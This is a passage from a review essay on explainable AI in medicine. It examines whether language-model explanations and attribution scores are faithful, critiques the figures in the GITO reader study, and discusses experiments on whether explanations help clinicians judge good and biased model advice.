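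The two sets of results also differ less than the papers' titles suggest. The explanations left about two thirds of the predictors' errors in place. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the models' answers vary at random, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that perfect explanations could have removed 78 per cent of errors for one model and 91 per cent for another, where the actual reductions were about 35 per cent. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. The measure is an average, as the paper acknowledges, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether the explanation for a particular patient is misleading.

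A positive gain doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, because any sensible remarks about the case might help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. Across the five model families, substitutes provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. The models' own explanations were consistently better by 2 to 4 percentage points, which is evidence that models can report something about their own decisions that outsiders can't infer. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, perhaps because the models judge cases in similar ways.

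If models could describe their own criteria accurately, they should also be able to identify what would change their answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked the same six models for counterfactual explanations on the same number of MedQA questions. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a chosen alternative answer correct, and then answer the altered question. For a question about a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, MedGemma changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose.

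Small changes to a case produced the target answer in only 25.3 per cent of 900 attempts. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3 per cent of its attempts, and the other five models averaged about 18 per cent. The task may have been unfair, because the target was simply the first answer option that differed from the model's own. There may be no small change that turns a case of Crohn's disease into a case of something else. Language models also judged whether each change was realistic, and no clinician checked their judgements.

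### Checking a narrator against the prediction model

When a language model narrates attribution scores, researchers can check its text against a separate model whose inputs they can change at will. Kamalov did this in the study of dementia prognosis, where part of the attribution went to tests whose results were hidden from the prediction model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family wrote 51,200 short reports for doctors in memory clinics, based on the predicted risk, the signed scores and some of the patient's measurements.

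The most useful sentence in such a report may be about a test the patient hasn't had, such as "an amyloid scan would not change this assessment". Kamalov could check these sentences because the patients' records were complete and the results had only been hidden. A program put the hidden result back, ran the prediction model again, and counted the assessment as changed if the risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. If the predicted risk was 35 per cent without the scan and 52 per cent with it, the sentence about the scan was false.

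The table shows how often the reports acknowledged that a test was missing, and how often their statements about the value of a missing test were correct:

| Instructions to the narrator | Missing test acknowledged, small models | Missing test acknowledged, Claude Sonnet | Statement about its value correct, small models | Statement about its value correct, Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
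| The same, with a list of the missing tests | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Fill in a template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Fill in a template and correct any claim that fails a check | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

Listing the missing tests made the small models much more likely to mention them, but it couldn't help any narrator judge how much those tests mattered, because the scores don't show how a missing result would change the prediction. The small models mostly exaggerated the effect. In 71 per cent of their statements, they claimed that a missing test would change the assessment, but it actually did so in 26 per cent.

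Claude Sonnet's 6 and 17 per cent probably make it look worse than it was. The paper's totals include almost 400 of the model's statements that are missing from the table sorting statements into "would change" and "would not change", and the error counts add up only if all of the missing statements were counted as wrong. These may have been noncommittal remarks, such as saying that a scan could be helpful. Only 540 of the model's statements came from the two conditions without a template, so noncommittal remarks could account for most of its errors there.

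The 99.9 per cent figure shows only that Claude Sonnet can correct a sentence when given the answer, because the program told it which claims were false and let it try again up to three times. In a real clinic, nobody has the missing result, but a hospital could run the prediction model on a range of plausible results and report how many would change the prediction.

Kamalov also checked whether the reports correctly stated which variables raised the risk and which lowered it. The small models were correct about 87 per cent of the time under all four sets of instructions, and Claude Sonnet was correct more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The automatic correction did not help the small models because the program rarely recognised these claims. In a sample where a language model found 8,615 of them, the program found 120. Claude models also judged the accuracy of the reports, and one of these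 judges had drafted the annotations that Kamalov used to calibrate them, although a physician had confirmed the annotations.

Near-perfect accuracy on these claims shows only that the text matches the scores. Claude Sonnet's narration was accurate in this sense, but the scores it described included contributions from tests whose results the prediction model had never received. Some reports stated that an amyloid scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from the value substituted for the missing scan result. The real result might have changed the prediction a great deal.

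When more of the attribution went to missing tests, the small language models writing the rationales cited those tests as evidence more often. Kamalov reports that the odds of citing them doubled with each one-unit increase in their share of the attribution, but one unit is the difference between none of the attribution and all of it. If a fifth of the attribution went to missing tests, the odds would be only about 15 per cent higher than if none did.

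A program can also work out a rationale's important claims before a language model writes it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. Language models first translate a trial's entry criteria and a patient's record into logical conditions. A solver, a program that applies logical rules exactly, then decides whether the patient is eligible. It also finds the smallest set of conditions that would reverse the decision, such as the cancer reaching stage IV, and a language model puts the result into words.

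Changing those conditions always reverses the solver's decision, so the reasons it outputs are faithful to that decision. The translation can still be wrong, as the paper acknowledges, and so can the final wording. The approach suits trial eligibility because the criteria are already rules. Most clinical prediction models have no such rules for a solver to use, but a program can still rerun the models with altered inputs and give the results to the language model that writes the rationale.

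### What a check of GITO's narrative would involve

An auditor would learn little by comparing GPT-4o's text with GITO's five scores, even if the two agreed completely. The scores no longer have signs, so the auditor can't use them to check whether a variable raised or lowered a forecast. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the scores by ablation, so text that matched them exactly could still misdescribe what the forecasts depend on.

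Kamalov's method checks claims by rerunning the model instead of relying on the scores. GPT-4o wrote that the patient's respiratory rate and tidal volume reinforced the benefit of vasopressors. To check the claim about respiratory rate, an auditor could set it to the cohort average and rerun GITO's forecasts with and without the drug. If both forecasts fell by 4 mmHg, respiratory rate would affect the forecasts but not the predicted benefit, and the claim would be false. If the gap between the forecasts shrank from 12 to 9 mmHg, the claim would be true of GITO. Rerunning GITO can't show whether the drug would really help the patient more because of their respiratory rate.

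The auditor would need a separate test of whether the scores influenced GPT-4o's own recommendation of vasopressors. The auditor could keep the four forecast curves and the patient's values the same, swap the five scores among the variables, and ask for a new recommendation. Because GPT-4o's answers may vary, the auditor would need to do this many times and compare the results with repeats of the original request. If the recommendations stayed the same, the scores probably had little influence on them. If GPT-4o also explained just as convincingly why the swapped scores supported vasopressors, its original explanation could not count as evidence that the original scores were right just because it was persuasive.

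## What clinicians do when they are shown attributions

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined highlights did, and a faithful one may make no difference. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers give clinicians real cases with and without it and compare their answers. Zhang and colleagues tested GITO this way on predicting which patients would need a breathing tube again (re-intubation) within six hours of coming off a ventilator, rather than on the choice of vasopressors.

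### GITO's reader study

The cases were 205 patients from the Boston database with heart failure or acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Three senior doctors, three junior doctors and three medical students took part. They saw each patient's age, sex, diagnosis and twelve hours of vital signs. Each participant went through all the cases twice, once unaided and once with GITO's output, which consisted of a predicted risk of re-intubation and an explanation based on attributions. Six participants worked unaided first, and the other three used GITO first.

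| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with GITO | GITO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 59.5% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| Re-intubated patients identified | 82.4% | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| Time for all 205 cases | 205.6 minutes | 52.6 minutes | – |

Zhang and colleagues credit GITO's explanations with the improvement, but the whole gain could have come from the predicted risk, because every clinician in the assisted round received both and no condition showed the risk alone. A clinician who read no explanations, copied GITO's answer in a random 85 per cent of cases and ignored it in the rest would also have been right 73.2 per cent of the time.

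However, copying at random can't explain the second row. It would have identified about 73 per cent of the re-intubated patients, whereas the assisted clinicians identified 89.8 per cent, more than they or GITO did alone. They seem to have combined GITO's output with their own judgement. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but they could have achieved it using the risk alone, for instance by treating even a moderately raised risk as a warning.

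The time per case fell from about 60 seconds to 15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attributions directed the clinicians' attention to the most relevant variables. Fifteen seconds seems too short to check twelve hours of vital signs against an explanation, so the clinicians may well have looked mainly at the predicted risk. Six of the nine clinicians had also seen all the cases before.

After seeing GITO's output, the clinicians corrected many of their own wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this shows the clinicians did not passively accept the output, but clinicians who passively accepted a more accurate model's output would also correct many wrong answers. A better test would be how often the clinicians abandoned a right answer when GITO was wrong, which Zhang and colleagues do not report in their results section.

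It is also unclear which prediction the explanations were for. A second neural network calculated the risk from the twelve hours of measurements and GITO's forecasts for the next six hours. The methods section describes attributions for the forecasts but not for this second network. The clinicians may therefore have seen an explanation of an intermediate step next to a risk that depended on other things.

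The paper also contradicts itself on several basic figures:

| | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the comparison above | 9 | 3 |
| Students' accuracy without GITO | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Gain in accuracy with GITO | 14.7 points | 13.7 points |
| Patients who needed re-intubation | 43% | 67 of 205, or 33% |

A related paper comparing students with language models reports three human participants in its methods section and four in its results. Its abstract attributes a gain of 14.7 points to clinicians, but it was the students who improved by that amount, from 58.7 to 73.4 per cent. The paper also gives unaided students a score of 55.6 per cent, which may be a copying error because GPT-5.1, one of the language models, has the same score.

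The most important uncertainty is how many patients were re-intubated. GITO's reported accuracy, precision and recall all fit 89 patients, or 43 per cent, but the class weights that Zhang and colleagues used in training fit 67. Always predicting "no re-intubation" would be right for 57 per cent of patients if 89 were re-intubated, and for 67 per cent if 67 were. In the second case, the unaided clinicians did worse than this rule, and their improvement with GITO looks less impressive.

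GITO's score may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues say they used 70 per cent of the dataset for training and kept 15 per cent for testing, which would be about 31 of the 205 patients, yet they report results for all 205. If most of these patients were in the training data, GITO's accuracy on new patients could be well below 75.6 per cent, and so could the accuracy of the clinicians it assists.

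### Separating the prediction from the explanation

An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons included the condition missing from GITO's study. They read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a map of the pixels to which the model was most sensitive. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, counts the experiment among eight studies with a low risk of bias, or 15.7 per cent of those it assessed.

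| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 82.5% |
| Prediction | 87.7% |
| Prediction and map | 88.5% |

The map's contribution was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven of 875 readings if every neurosurgeon read every scan. Without the middle condition, the researchers would have found a gain of 6 percentage points and could easily have credited all of it to the explanations, even though 5.2 points came from the prediction. This shows how much omitting that condition can matter, though it doesn't prove that the same happened with GITO, whose users saw named variables instead of highlighted pixels.

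*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared healthcare professionals' reactions to a model's output with and without an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, their trust or their understanding of how the model had reached its recommendation. Less experienced professionals found the tool more helpful, even without an explanation.

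In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted software's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came as results only or as results with SHAP values. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each kind of display, they made decisions about six patient descriptions, once before seeing the advice and once after. The researchers varied the order of the displays to cancel out practice effects. Participants who trusted the software more, and were more satisfied with it, also tended to accept its advice more.

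This experiment separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, which GITO's study couldn't do. The experiment's abstract reports clinicians' acceptance of the advice, but not whether their final decisions were right. A clinical explanation that raised acceptance of good and bad advice alike would persuade clinicians without helping them tell the two apart.

Suppose clinicians disagree with a model in 100 cases where only one side can be right, and the model is right in 70.

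| Explanation | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Total accepted | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 40 | 46 |
| Persuasive | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 60 | 54 |
| Informative | 42 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 48 | 66 |

Clinicians accept the model's advice most often when they see the persuasive explanation, but they don't make their best decisions with it. Their decisions are still better than with no explanation, because the model is right more often than they are in these cases, so any pressure to agree with it helps on average. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't show that clinicians used an explanation to tell good advice from bad. If the model were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, the same explanation would make their decisions worse.

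A study must include some wrong advice to show whether explanations help clinicians judge the advice or only persuade them to follow it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, as the paper acknowledges, so clinicians who agreed with the software were always right. The improvement it reports could therefore have come from explanations that would have been just as persuasive for a wrong diagnosis.

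### Explanations of deliberately biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which they deliberately made some of the advice wrong. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

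Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model most. Two of the cases came without any model output, and the clinicians' accuracy on these was about 73 per cent. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one.

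One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, even though pneumonia affects the lungs. Most of the results below come from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, which reports them as changes from the clinicians' accuracy without a model. The last result comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

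| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

Both differences between the columns favour the heatmaps, but they are small. If the clinicians made three diagnoses per case, each cell is based on roughly 2,000 diagnoses, and the standard error of a difference between two cells in a row is about 1.4 percentage points, or more if answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Even if the difference for the biased models is real, the heatmaps prevented only about a fifth of the harm from those models.

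Without heatmaps, the harm from the biased predictions was almost four times as large as the benefit from the standard ones, so a model that was biased in this way for one patient in five would have had no net benefit.

This result gives reason to doubt that clinicians will recognize a bad model when its explanation is implausible, as in the earlier example of the monitor serial number. The heatmaps gave clinicians a similar warning, but most of the harm remained. The result also matters for regulation, because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent enough for clinicians to review.

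Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the attribution and what it is meant to communicate. A patch of colour over the spine shows where the model picked up information, but a clinician still has to work out that the information was the patient's age. They would also need to know that highlighting outside the lungs is a reason to ignore the prediction, not just a sign that the heatmap is imprecise.

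A list of variables might have worked better, because "Age: +0.4" is much more explicit than a coloured spine. But older people get pneumonia more often, so a clinician could find "age" plausible and never suspect that the model was using little else. To detect this, they would have to see how large the score was for patients with clear lungs, and each clinician saw the biased models' output for only three patients.

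The participants were also answering a survey, with no real patient to examine and no experience with the model. Clinicians who worked with such a model for months might learn to distrust it for older patients, or they might get used to relying on it. The experiment can't show which would happen.

### What clinicians say they want

Interviews help explain why clinicians might pay little attention to whether an explanation is faithful. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians discussed two patients for whom a model had correctly predicted a deterioration alarm up to eight hours ahead. For each patient, they saw the three variables that each of two explanation methods ranked as most important.

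For one patient, the top variable from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and none of the other method's three variables did. For the other patient, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently. These disagreements did not much concern the participants as long as the alert was accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and twelve saw an explanation mainly as a prompt to review the patient. One senior doctor said "the fact they don't agree is not [an issue]", because different evidence can lead to the same conclusion.

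Ignoring disagreement between explanations is reasonable for clinicians who are going to examine the patient anyway. If an alert says that a patient is deteriorating, the nurse will check the airway, breathing and circulation whether the screen shows heart rate or oxygen saturation. Ignoring the disagreement is riskier when the explanation is supposed to help clinicians decide whether to believe the alert. Two explanations of the same prediction can name different variables and both be faithful, because they can use different baselines. But the disagreement may also mean that one of them is wrong, and clinicians who ignore it may miss the error.

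The participants' tolerance also depended on the alerts being right, as they were in the cases Rahman's team chose. Wards rarely meet this condition, since nobody knows whether an alert is right when it goes off, and models such as Epic's sepsis model raise many false alarms. Rahman suggests that future research should examine plausible predictions that conflict with the clinicians' own reasoning.

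Fourteen people, recruited through the researchers' contacts and then through each other, can't represent all intensive-care staff. The interviews also recorded only what clinicians said they would do, which may be unreliable, since the family doctors in Plymouth were often wrong about what had affected their own decisions.

Clinicians' preferences can conflict with an explanation's faithfulness to the model. Ten of Rahman's participants wanted explanations to show useful information such as physiological trends instead of routine facts such as length of stay. Yet length of stay was the most important variable in two of the three deterioration models that Brankovic and colleagues explained. If a model relies on length of stay, an explanation that omits it will mislead clinicians. Developers would have to remove the variable from the model itself to meet this request without misleading them.

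In another set of interviews, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians strongly supported SHAP displays, and many said the explanations fitted their clinical experience. One was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, at the top: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. After a brief explanation, most participants found the display intuitive. Their approval is good evidence that the display was plausible and easy to read, but they had no way to judge whether it was faithful to the model.

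How software presents an explanation may affect people's trust more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one variable at a time, in experiments with medical students and members of the public. Participants reported more trust and better comprehension with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people preferred text.

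If the clinical explanations in the transfusion study were in prose, their format could therefore explain some of their advantage. The effect of format is also a reason for caution about GITO, which uses GPT-4o to turn its scores into fluent paragraphs. In the review's largest randomised comparison, 118 people without medical expertise likewise found counterfactual explanations easier to understand and more trustworthy than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. These preferences do not show which explanation describes the model correctly.

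### Does clinical AI need explanations?

These experiments bear on a dispute about what should justify using a model that nobody can understand by inspecting it. In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued for relying on rigorous validation of the model instead of explanations of its predictions. Cynthia Rudin argues for models that are interpretable by design, which need no separate explanation. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues defended explanations.

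If Ghassemi and colleagues are right, clinicians' accuracy should depend on the model's quality, and adding an explanation should change it little. The results fit this well. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, replacing the standard model with a biased one lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while adding heatmaps changed it by about 2. The neurosurgeons benefited from the prediction and gained almost nothing more from the map. Rahman's interviewees also prioritized accuracy.

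Validation has to test the model on the decision it will inform. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death improved predictions on the hospital records in the pneumonia project, so more validation on similar records would have made the neural network look safer. A randomised trial of the model's advice could have exposed the danger, but some patients with asthma might have died in the process.

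This problem is worse for counterfactual predictions such as GITO's, which hospital records can't confirm. A hospital could validate the model first, as advised, and still not know whether three of the four curves on the screen were right. Attributions don't show whether the curves are right either, but they might reveal that a forecast depends on something absurd.

If Rudin is right, a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one, and people who read it will find errors they would otherwise miss. The later pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues supports both claims, since it was as accurate as random forests and exposed the asthma rule. The same may not hold for hourly intensive-care records, where a patient's condition depends on how dozens of measurements change together.

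Zhou and colleagues cite Rudin's argument to support their ECG model and conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. But they trained an ensemble of trees and explained it afterwards with SHAP, the kind of practice Rudin argues against. Their inputs were familiar ECG measurements, which makes the attributions easier to read, but the calculation that combines them is still too complex to follow. The model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a model that is interpretable by design would have been.

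None of the experiments in this section tested whether clinicians make better decisions with a model that is interpretable by design. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the heatmaps of the biased models showed the right problem and still didn't prevent most of the errors. An accurate account of a model may therefore not be enough to change a decision. The people who noticed the asthma rule could also study the whole model without a patient waiting, whereas a doctor on a ward round who sees one patient's position on one curve has much less information.

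Cinà and colleagues' defence requires that explanations reveal errors that validation misses. The best support for this comes from people inspecting models rather than using them to treat patients. Two examples are the asthma rule and the differences that Vallon and colleagues' clinicians saw between two equally accurate models.

The support is much weaker for decisions about individual patients. The small advantages of heatmaps in the study by Jabbour and colleagues and the high share of re-intubated patients that clinicians identified with GITO both favor explanations, but the first result could be chance and the second could come from the predicted risk. The transfusion study would support explanations only if clinicians had become more willing to accept good advice but not bad advice.

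The three positions are easier to reconcile for a hospital choosing a model than for a doctor using one. The hospital can validate its candidates, prefer a readable model if it is accurate enough, and use attributions to look for faults in the others. The main disagreement is over whether a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment should also see the attributions. If attributions mostly make the doctor more willing to agree with the model, they will help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong.
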